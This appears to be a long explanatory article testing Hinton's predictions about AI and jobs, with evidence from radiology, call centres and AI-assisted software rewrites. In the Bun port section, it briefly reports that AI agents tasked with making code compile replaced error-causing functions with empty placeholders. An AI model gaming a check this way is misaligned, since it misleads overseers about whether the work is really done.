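People have often predicted that machines would replace workers. According to Booth's article, Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would make her subjects beggars. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes coined the term "technological unemployment", and in 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Not all of these cases are evidence against Hinton's prediction. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, so his error doesn't show what happens when they can do it. The knitting machine is a better precedent, but it could only knit, and the people it displaced could do many other things.

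At Georgetown, Hinton acknowledged that workers displaced by earlier technologies usually found other jobs. But he said that "if AI gets as smart as people", it can do any job those workers might move to, according to the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service (2025). He had earlier asked Bartlett what new jobs AI would create if it can do all mundane intellectual labour, and said a person would have to be very skilled to have a job that AI couldn't just do.

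If Hinton is right about this, elasticity no longer matters for jobs. The formula for labour applies only while each extra unit of output needs some human time. If AI can produce the extra units alone, and more cheaply than a person, customers can buy a hundred times as much without companies hiring anyone.

But the reply is conditional, and Hinton has been very unsure about the timing. In the Bartlett interview, he guessed that superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at almost everything, might arrive in 20 years or less, but said it could take 50. AI has improved quickly since then and already outperforms experts in some fields, but in 2026 it still could not do most whole jobs. Hinton's advice about plumbing also implies that people will have work for about another decade, although an office worker would need years of training to do it.

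Hinton has a more modest reply that does not depend on AI matching people at everything. Fore reports that at Georgetown he accepted that AI would create some new jobs, but did not expect nearly as many as it would eliminate. This is the reply that matters for the next few years, but it is a guess about relative numbers, and Hinton gave no figures for either.

### How quickly the effects arrive

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review. This is evidence against the argument, made by some sceptics, that AI will change employment slowly because employers take a long time to adopt new technology.

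The economic effects have been much slower to appear. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Why AI Isn’t Boosting the Economy*, presenter Hal Weitzman interviewed Anders Humlum, a Chicago Booth economist who has studied AI in Denmark. Weitzman described the effects Humlum found on company earnings and economic growth as "paltry", and asked whether it was too early or whether AI would turn out to be overrated. Small effects are consistent with either explanation, and with the gap that Massenkoff and McCrory found between what AI could do and what people used it for.

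Hinton could still be right about where AI is heading if its effects come slowly, but the speed matters a great deal to the people affected. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI could displace about 9% of the US workforce, or 15 million people, over the next decade. Spread evenly, that is 1.5 million a year. Some of them would retire and others would find new jobs, so unemployment would rise by much less than nine percentage points. If all 15 million lost their jobs within a year or two, far more of them would be looking for work at once.

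### Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a forecast that is much easier to test than Hinton's. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs in one to five years (by May 2030 at the latest), and that unemployment could reach 20%. Unlike Hinton's prediction for 2026, this forecast is explicitly about people losing jobs.

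Junior staff will probably be affected first. According to Huxiu's commentary on the October interview, junior programmers write basic code, young analysts tidy up data, and new editors do background research and first drafts. These tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to check, and they fill much of a beginner's week. Having a mixture of tasks therefore protects junior staff the least. Employers might later regret saving money this way, because beginners become senior staff partly by doing this work.

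Losing half of entry-level office jobs would not by itself raise unemployment to 20%, because most workers do not hold such jobs. Unemployment would reach that level only if the losses spread to other workers or a very deep recession followed. Fore also reports a narrower warning from Senator Mark Warner, who said that unemployment among recent college graduates could reach 25% within two to three years.

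Amodei has since retreated from his forecast. By July 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he was saying that automation may expand what people are responsible for. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that AI would not lead to a global "jobs apocalypse". Their change of tone is weak evidence for or against job losses, because both men sell AI products and neither the original forecast nor the retreat came with a published model.

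### What each side has to assume

Hinton can be right about a particular occupation only if AI can do a large share of the work at a lower cost, and the lower cost doesn't bring in enough new business to make up for the work people lose. For his forecast of massive unemployment to be right, this would have to be true of most occupations, and AI would also have to take most of the new work or take the old work faster than people could move to other jobs.

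Huang has to assume that demand for most kinds of work will grow at least as fast as productivity, or that enough new jobs will appear elsewhere, and that people will still be needed to do them. Garicano, Li and Wu can assume less, because an occupation can survive even without growing demand for what it produces if its remaining tasks really are hard to separate and share out.

These assumptions can hold in one occupation and fail in the next, which is one reason economists have not reached a verdict. Weldon reports in *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* that a panel of economists could not say whether this time is different. Hinton is not sure about the long run either. He compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, where a driver can see clearly for 100 yards but see nothing at 200. He told Sanders that "we can see clearly for a year or two", but that nobody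 has any idea what will happen in ten years. His prediction about AI's abilities in 2026 fell within the period he thinks people can foresee. He gave no date for massive unemployment, and if it depends on AI becoming as smart as people, it may be well beyond that period.

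## What became of Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists?

Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans, looked much further ahead than his forecast for 2026. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists "within 5 years". He then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The fullest transcript is in *Is the Singularity Near*, an article on a website about MRI scans.

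Those ten years ran out in 2026. The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction, that AI would take over the task of diagnosis, was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on many things outside it. The range of five to ten years applied to the prediction, so it was a timetable for what AI would be able to do. But the advice made sense only if hospitals would also use the software in place of doctors, so Hinton was also claiming that AI would replace radiologists on roughly the same timetable.

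### Radiologists are in short supply

Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, estimates that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which quotes him, also reports that employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before.

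Hospitals did not take Hinton's advice about training either. Deena Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US residency programmes, in which new doctors train as specialists, offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, up 4% on the year before. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped recruiting trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out from about 2021 and the present shortage would be much worse.

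Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites a projection that the profession will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades. That is a little under 0.8% a year, slightly slower than in the past decade.

Hospitals are also short of technologists, who carry out the scans. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer than a labour market of its size should have, though both men run training schemes there. The shortage is weak evidence about whether Hinton was right, because his forecast was about interpreting scans, not taking them.

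### More than a thousand approved tools

Companies have meanwhile brought many radiology software products to market. By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,451 AI devices, 1,104 of them for radiology, according to RT Medical's *Radiology Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI*. Mesko (2026) reports in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the total had passed 1,600 by September 2026.

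These numbers are weak evidence of how well the tools work. The FDA cleared nearly all the devices through its streamlined route for products similar to ones already on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of the study. Researchers had evaluated just three for their effect on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

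Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of US radiologists use AI in some way, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those trying out or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. Some hospitals use AI much more extensively. One health system uses more than 250 models, mostly in radiology and cardiology, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

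Most of this software helps radiologists, who still read the scans. In CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, radiologists describe using AI to decide which scans to read first, sharpen images and summarise reports. Rad AI sells a tool that writes the conclusions section of a report, and Quiroz-Gutierrez says the tool saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift.

### Why AI did not replace them

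Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time reading images. They spent more time on other work, such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. If AI had done all the reading and the number of scans had stayed the same, those hospitals would still have needed about 64% of their radiologists. But some radiologists spend much more of their time reading, so their jobs are much more exposed to automation. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies on each night shift as an emergency radiologist.

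The software could also do far fewer tasks than a radiologist. In 2017, a year after Hinton's talk, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. For that one task, his prediction came true four years early. But most radiology models look for a single condition in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but a minority of the scans.

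Many models also did worse in new hospitals. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from elsewhere, because hospitals use different equipment and record data differently. Developers often did not check for this. Of the 2024 models with a disclosed number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

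Well before 2016, there was evidence that software that did well in tests might not help in the clinic. By 2010, US clinics were using an older kind of computer-aided diagnosis on about 74% of mammograms, after it had done well in trials. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

Even a very accurate model would have faced rules that keep a doctor in charge. The FDA asks for much stronger evidence for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. Makers of autonomous software must show, for example, that it will reject blurry scans. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a doctor has checked, partly because one faulty program could harm many patients. Medicare and Medicaid, the US government's health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if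 a licensed doctor does the final reading. A hospital that replaced its radiologists would therefore risk losing its insurance cover and much of its income.

Finally, radiologists' workload grew. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that their case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Workloads also grew when hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose by 98% within a year of the switch. US patients had 60% more imaging per person in 2008 than in 2000, and Mousa writes that no radiologists were laid off.

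AI probably explains only a small part of the recent growth in scans, because the US population has aged and more people have health insurance. Radiology therefore isn't yet a real test of whether elastic demand protects jobs from AI. The extra scans kept radiologists busy because a radiologist still had to read them.

### What newer models change

General-purpose models could solve the narrowness problem, since one model can examine any kind of image and describe whatever it finds. Their early results in radiology were poor. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested leading models on 50 difficult cases. The best, GPT-5, diagnosed 30% correctly, compared with 45% for trainee radiologists and 83% for qualified ones. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's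 new model had scored 51%. The researchers chose unusually hard cases, so the scores do not show how the models would do on routine scans.

In the second version of the test, which has 200 cases, models also rate their confidence and can answer "I don't know". Many of the 16 models tested gave wrong findings with full confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. This may matter more than the average score for replacing doctors, because a radiologist has to check every AI reading if the hospital can't tell which ones to trust.

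By late 2026, the most impressive results came from broad models trained specifically on medical images. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain and nerve imaging studies from routine care. It can interpret a whole examination, write the report and compare the scans with a patient's earlier ones. It outperformed leading general-purpose and medical models on data from several countries, which suggests that losing accuracy in new hospitals is becoming less of a problem. But outperforming other AI models doesn't show that it reads scans better than a radiologist.

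General-purpose models can still be less accurate than specialized ones. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) gave photographs of 200 skin lesions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and each diagnosed 42% correctly. A small image-recognition network from 2015, which Lynch had trained further on skin images for about 20 minutes, diagnosed 62% correctly. The test did not cover radiology, but it is a reason not to assume that the newest general-purpose model is the best at reading medical images.

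Regulators have begun to allow software to work alone. In September 2026, the company Vara received European certification for software that reports normal breast-screening scans without a radiologist's review (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). The certificate covers 32 countries. Most women who attend screening do not have cancer, so normal scans are a large part of the work.

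Some US employers would like to go further. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece in AuntMinnie, quotes him and disagrees. If Katz is right, regulation now protects some radiologists' jobs more than the limits of AI do. Radiologists would still have the work of advising other doctors and treating patients.

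### Hinton's account of his mistake

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His explanation is a generous reading of his 2016 remarks. He may have had only image analysis in mind when he compared AI with radiologists, but when he said there were already plenty of radiologists, he was talking about how many doctors hospitals needed.

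He explained himself more fully in June 2026 on the *Big Technology Podcast*. A clip from the interview spread online in September, and Bolt (2026) wrote about it for Townhall in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*. In the transcript of the excerpt, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton gave two main reasons for his error. He had overlooked that demand for health care is elastic, a point he had stressed to Bartlett a year earlier. He had also known too little about radiologists' work. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student, a qualified doctor who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a job where he only interpreted scans.

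Hinton now remembers predicting that radiologists would stop reading scans in about five years, which is closer to a claim that AI would replace them by a certain date than his original words were. He also recalled the forecast as "just a lecture at a hospital". The famous recording is from the Toronto conference, though he mentioned there that he had said the same thing at a hospital.

Hinton agreed that he had been "way early", but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists perhaps consulted in "a few very tricky cases". This goes further than what he told the *New York Times* a year before, when he expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. He said he didn't know for sure whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today, but he thinks they will keep doing other work, such as discussing treatment with patients. He set no new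 deadline in the excerpt, which makes this forecast much harder to prove wrong.

Bolt concludes from the interview that higher productivity does not necessarily put people out of work. But Hinton applies that argument only to work with elastic demand. He told the same interviewer that call centre work is not so elastic and that AI would replace the people who do it.

### Does the mistake discredit the 2026 forecast?

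The radiology case is a strong reason not to read Hinton's CNN interview as a forecast of layoffs. His worst mistake in 2016 was to go straight from what AI would be able to do to how many doctors hospitals should train. Journalists repeated that mistake when they turned his 2025 forecast, which gave dates only for what AI would be able to do, into a forecast of job losses.

Hinton was also overconfident in 2016 about what AI would be able to do. AI beat radiologists at some narrow tasks within five years, but it did not become better at reading scans in general, and nearly nine years later GPT-5 was still far behind them on hard cases. This is a reason to doubt Hinton when he calls something obvious and places it five or ten years away. It is a weaker reason to doubt his CNN forecast, which covered only the next year and was based on a measured trend. One missed forecast is also too little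 to establish how reliable a forecaster he is.

Gans draws a more hopeful conclusion about jobs in general. He compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Radiology was clearly at risk from AI, so its good health should give people more confidence that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. But this inference only works if other workers are in a similar position. Radiologists have licences, liability rules and payment rules that require a doctor to be involved, and most office workers have nothing like them.

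Mousa thinks many sophisticated knowledge jobs resemble radiology, with varied tasks, high stakes and elastic demand. Her counterexample is content moderation, which involves huge numbers of quick decisions that don't legally require a licensed professional. Machines make 94% of those decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

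## What happened to call centre jobs?

Call centre staff have almost none of the legal protection that has kept radiologists in work. New customer service representatives in the United States typically need a high school diploma and two to four weeks of training, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and only some of those who deal with insurance or finance need a licence. Call centre work is also the only job that Hinton said AI could already replace, so if employers are replacing people with AI anywhere, they are probably doing it in call centres.

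By late 2026 AI was answering most customer questions at some companies, and call centre employment worldwide was falling, but only by a few per cent.

### How AI handles a customer's request

Suppose a customer contacts an online shop because it has charged her twice. If she phones, software first turns her speech into text. A language model then identifies what she wants, however she phrases it. Older phone menus and chatbots could only match her words against a list written in advance.

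The model checks her identity, perhaps with an order number, and looks up her payments in the shop's billing system. It also looks up the refund policy, because a model working from memory may generate a policy that doesn't exist. If it finds two identical payments, it can refund one through the payment system and send her the date to expect the money. The shop decides which records the model may read, which it may change, and how large a refund it can give without approval.

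The model transfers the customer to a person if she asks for one, if the refund is above the limit, or if the records don't match what she says. In a good system, that person receives a summary of the conversation, so the customer doesn't have to explain everything again.

AI therefore does best with requests that can be settled using the company's records and rules, such as tracking a parcel, changing an address or cancelling an order. It does worse when the records are wrong, when the fair answer is an exception to the rules, or when somebody has to chase another department. The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly expects automated systems to take over more of the simple tasks, while some companies keep their own staff for complex inquiries such as refunding accounts or confirming insurance coverage. However, a model with access to the payment system can now make a simple refund by itself.

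Companies' own success rates can mislead because a customer who gives up in frustration ends the conversation without reaching a person, just like one whose problem is solved. The number of customers who come back with the same problem is more informative.

### Employment worldwide

The best global figures come from *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm that estimates headcounts largely from people's online career profiles. It found that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The latest fall was the steepest.

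The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment kept pace with other office and administrative work until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. After that, it stalled or shrank while other white-collar work continued to grow. A general slump would have hurt the other office jobs too, so something specific to call centres must have changed, although the comparison can't show that it was AI.

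Call centres could shrink by 2% a year, about the average rate in Revelio's data, without laying anyone off. Roughly half of customer service agents leave the job after a year, according to McKinsey figures in Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*, so a call centre that replaced 96% of them would shrink at that rate.

Workers who leave call centres rarely move into better jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get more out of a product), or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These shares exclude people who didn't find another job. Call centres have also been one of the main ways for women and young people in poorer countries to get a first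 office job, so the loss of openings is more serious than a 5.3% fall might seem.

### Growth in the Philippines

The Philippines is a counterexample. Its contact centre and business process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Ayeng (2026) wrote in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* that the industry's association reported the growth as 4% and presented it as a sign that AI was helping.

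Philippine employment can grow while the global total falls, because companies in richer countries move work there. The Philippine total also includes people who do back-office work, such as healthcare administration, and never speak to a customer. It covers 2025, so it doesn't show what happened in 2026.

The Straits Times points out that a growing industry may still have lost jobs to AI, since firms can cut some posts while adding others, and might have hired more people without AI. The wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. It originally aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028, which would have required growth of about 9.6% a year, but its best case is now 2.14 million, or roughly 4% a year. The old target was probably too ambitious even without AI, so the revision is weak evidence that AI has had an effect.

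Manila Bulletin (2025) reported a World Bank finding that two-thirds of Philippine exporters of digital services were actively implementing AI, but only a quarter had seen the structure of their jobs shift.

Jamaica did much worse. The number of outsourcing companies there fell from more than 90 to about 70 in the two years to March 2026, and employment fell too, according to *As BPO contracts, workers must prepare for change* (Gyles, 2026). Both countries offer foreign clients low wages and English-speaking staff, so these are evidently not enough to guarantee growth.

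### The official US figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,666,000 customer service representatives in 2025. Many of them work outside call centres, including in shops. The bureau expects 141,800 fewer by 2035, a fall of about 5%. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists larger projected losses only for cashiers and general office clerks. The bureau still projects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave.

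Customer service jobs may be falling faster than the bureau projects. In its survey of employers, the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, the Daily Herald reported. That is over 90% of the loss the bureau projects for a whole decade. Employment across all occupations grew by 0.8% in the same year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). But the bureau pools three years of responses to make each estimate, so these year-to-year changes are only approximate.

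These figures also stop in 2025. They bear on Hinton's remark about call centres, but not on what employers did in the following year.

### Klarna

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced that its chatbot, built with OpenAI's technology, was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). Conversations took two minutes on average, compared with 11 before, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. The fall in repeat inquiries suggests that the chatbot was solving problems and not just ending conversations quickly.

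A company can automate most of its customer contacts and still have most of the work left. Klarna still needed people for the other third of the chats. If those chats took as long as the ones the chatbot handled, they would need 350 people. But people presumably got the harder cases. If each took three times as long, the remaining third would need 1,050 people, more than the chatbot had replaced.

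The figure of 700 measured the amount of work done, not the number of people dismissed. Klarna relied on contractors for much of its customer service, so some of the lost jobs would have been at other companies.

In 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* treated this as a retreat, but Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, called it a change of priorities. He said the headlines were wrong and AI was getting more of the work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. His later figures support this. In the third quarter of 2025 he said the chatbot was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reported. The same article quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who thought Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI.

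Both accounts are partly right. Klarna gave up the idea that customers would be happy with AI alone, but it did not give the chatbot's work back to people. Siemiatkowski planned for AI to answer the easy questions and for human help to become a "VIP experience", CX Dive reported. Klarna would recruit some of the agents from its own customers, who could work when it suited them, like Uber drivers. These jobs are less secure than the full-time posts Klarna had used to measure the chatbot's work.

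In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* still listed Klarna among companies that had to rehire people after AI fell short of their expectations. That is misleading about the company as a whole. Klarna had shrunk from around 7,000 employees in 2022 to about 3,000 by early 2026, and planned to cut a third of its roles by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. It could do this without layoffs. Siemiatkowski said employees stay for an average of five years, so about a fifth leave each year. If Klarna hired nobody, it would fall from 3,000 employees to about 1,900 in two years.

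### Salesforce

Salesforce, the American business software company, made the largest cut of the three. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that he had reduced customer support by 44%, from 9,000 people to about 5,000, because "I need less heads," Fortune reported. He attributed the cut directly to AI.

Salesforce told CNBC in September 2025 that its AI agents had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer needed to fill every vacant support post, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into sales and other departments. Fewer than 4,000 people were therefore dismissed, but the loss of 4,000 support posts is still good evidence for the claim that AI is replacing jobs.

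Salesforce's account of needing far fewer people calls for caution because it also advertised Agentforce, the AI product that Salesforce used and sells. Much of the company's support work is technical help for business customers, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen at a phone company or an airline.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The smallest of these cuts, at Commonwealth Bank, failed the fastest. In July 2025 the bank said it would eliminate 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the decision, apologised, and admitted that it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant.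 It offered the 45 people the choice of keeping their jobs, moving to other roles or leaving.

Even if the bank's figure was correct, it probably didn't justify cutting 45 posts. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or a week's work for nine people. The average call would have had to last around 50 minutes to occupy 45 people. The voice bot may have handled its calls well enough and still have saved far less labour than the managers assumed.

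A strong union and a tribunal made this mistake public. Without them, customers might simply have waited longer, and the job cuts would have looked like successful automation.

### From helping staff to doing their work

*Generative AI at Work*, the best-known study of AI in customer support, found that AI helped workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The staged introduction let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with agents doing the same job without it.

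In the early version of the study, agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour, the figure Fortune (2026) gives. In the version published in 2025, the increase was 15%. Novices and less skilled agents improved the most, by around a third in the early version, while the most experienced gained little. The researchers attributed this to the AI learning from the best agents' conversations and passing their habits on to beginners.

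Even this kind of help can reduce the number of jobs. If each agent resolves 15% more issues and the number of issues stays the same, a company needs 13% fewer agents. That is more than twice the fall Revelio Labs has measured worldwide.

The company in the study introduced its assistant in 2020 and 2021, when a person still had to run every conversation. By 2024, Klarna's chatbot could handle a whole conversation. New staff gained the most from the assistant, but they may also lose the most if AI replaces workers, because it now handles the easy requests they used to learn on.

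There is some evidence that AI has reduced call centre employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the more exposed occupations, which include customer service, relative to the less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. The 16% applies to exposed occupations as a group, not to call centres alone, and the researchers describe their results as early evidence consistent with an AI effect, not proof of one.

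### Other explanations for the decline

Customer service employment rose during the pandemic, so some of the later fall may be a return to normal. *Employed full time*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows 1.86 million full-time customer service employees in the United States in 2021 and 2.16 million in 2023. The number dropped to 1.94 million in 2024 and barely changed in 2025, when it was still 3% higher than in 2021. This looks more like the end of a boom than steady replacement by technology that was improving every month.

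In a report that the Korean news site Newsway summarised in August 2026, Goldman Sachs said that job growth had slowed since the second half of 2022 in industries highly exposed to AI automation, with call centres a clear example. The slowdown was most marked in rich countries such as Germany, Australia and the United States. But AI can't have caused the start of the slowdown, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022 and companies needed time to build anything with it.

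However, the end of the pandemic boom is a poor explanation for the worldwide trend. A correction should slow as employment returns to normal, but in Revelio's data the decline was still getting steeper after two years.

Self-service is harder to separate from AI. A customer who tracks a parcel in an app doesn't need to call anyone, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics cites mobile applications and social media alongside automated systems as reasons for its projection. But apps and websites were also spreading during the decade in which call centre employment grew. They can explain the recent fall only if customers suddenly began using them much more, and one likely reason would be that AI made them better.

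Offshoring can explain lost jobs in the United States but not a worldwide decline, because it moves jobs from one country to another. AI may encourage offshoring. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that companies can trade labour between countries more easily when software helps with language. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If AI does encourage offshoring, an American agent would lose her job because AI made a Filipino agent more useful, which is not what Hinton meant by replacement.

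US politics may now slow call centre hiring in the Philippines. Around 75% of the Philippine industry's clients are in the United States, according to Manila Bulletin, and US politicians and regulators have proposed measures to discourage companies from sending calls abroad. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) describes outsourcing firms in the Philippines and India preparing to fight these measures. The Straits Times notes that clients could postpone expansion before any rule takes effect. If Philippine hiring weakens in 2027, AI will therefore not be the only possible cause.

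AI is probably the main reason that global call centre employment has kept falling since 2024, because none of the other causes fits both the timing and the contrast with other office work. But nobody has measured how much of the decline AI caused, and the decline is much smaller than some people in the industry expected. In July 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman described customer support as a job category that was "totally, totally gone", according to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

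Companies that buy call centre services seem to have made a similar mistake. Outsourcing firms told the consultancy DMG that their clients had expected to need far fewer human agents throughout 2026 and 2027. DMG Consulting's *Will AI Help or Hurt Contact Center BPOs?* (2026), published in August, reported that some reductions had happened but the large ones were not happening. Outsourcers have an obvious reason to say so, but their account fits the employment figures better than Altman's does.

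## Are fewer software engineers needed?

Hinton expected AI to replace software engineers later than call centre workers. He said that software projects would need very few people "in a few years' time", so the evidence from 2026 is only an interim test of that prediction.

By late 2026, one engineer could direct AI agents through a rewrite that would once have taken a team a year. People still had to decide what software should do and check that it did. The clearest job losses were among beginners and programmers who mainly turn other people's designs into code, and those losses began before AI could handle such large rewrites.

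### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and it kept crashing and leaking memory. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many memory mistakes before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source.

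Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448, with up to about 64 running at once. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

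At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of it worked yet. They then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and started on Bun's tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, agents sharing a folder interfered with each other's changes. Later, when their task was to make the code compile, they put empty placeholders in place of functions that caused errors. Spotting problems like these takes someone who knows the program well, and Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself.

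Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. The AI would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. The median US software developer earned $133,080 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so three of them would earn about $400,000 in a year. Using AI therefore reduced the time needed by a much larger proportion than the cost.

The 11 days also don't include the work that followed. The port broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. The team also acted on the findings of 11 rounds of AI security review. The Rust version was still a preview on 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, but Anthropic had been using it in Claude Code, its coding tool, since 17 June. Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" the change.

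### GitHub's Copilot rewrite

GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, similarly moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The move took about 14 and a half weeks, and GitHub spent roughly $120,000 on AI. GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), that is true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the port, but his teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new code.

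*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) adds that the port took roughly three weeks of Toub's own time, and that he thinks a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the three weeks exclude his teammates' hours. Toub is also a Distinguished Engineer, one of Microsoft's most senior technical grades, so his three weeks are weak evidence of what an average engineer could do.

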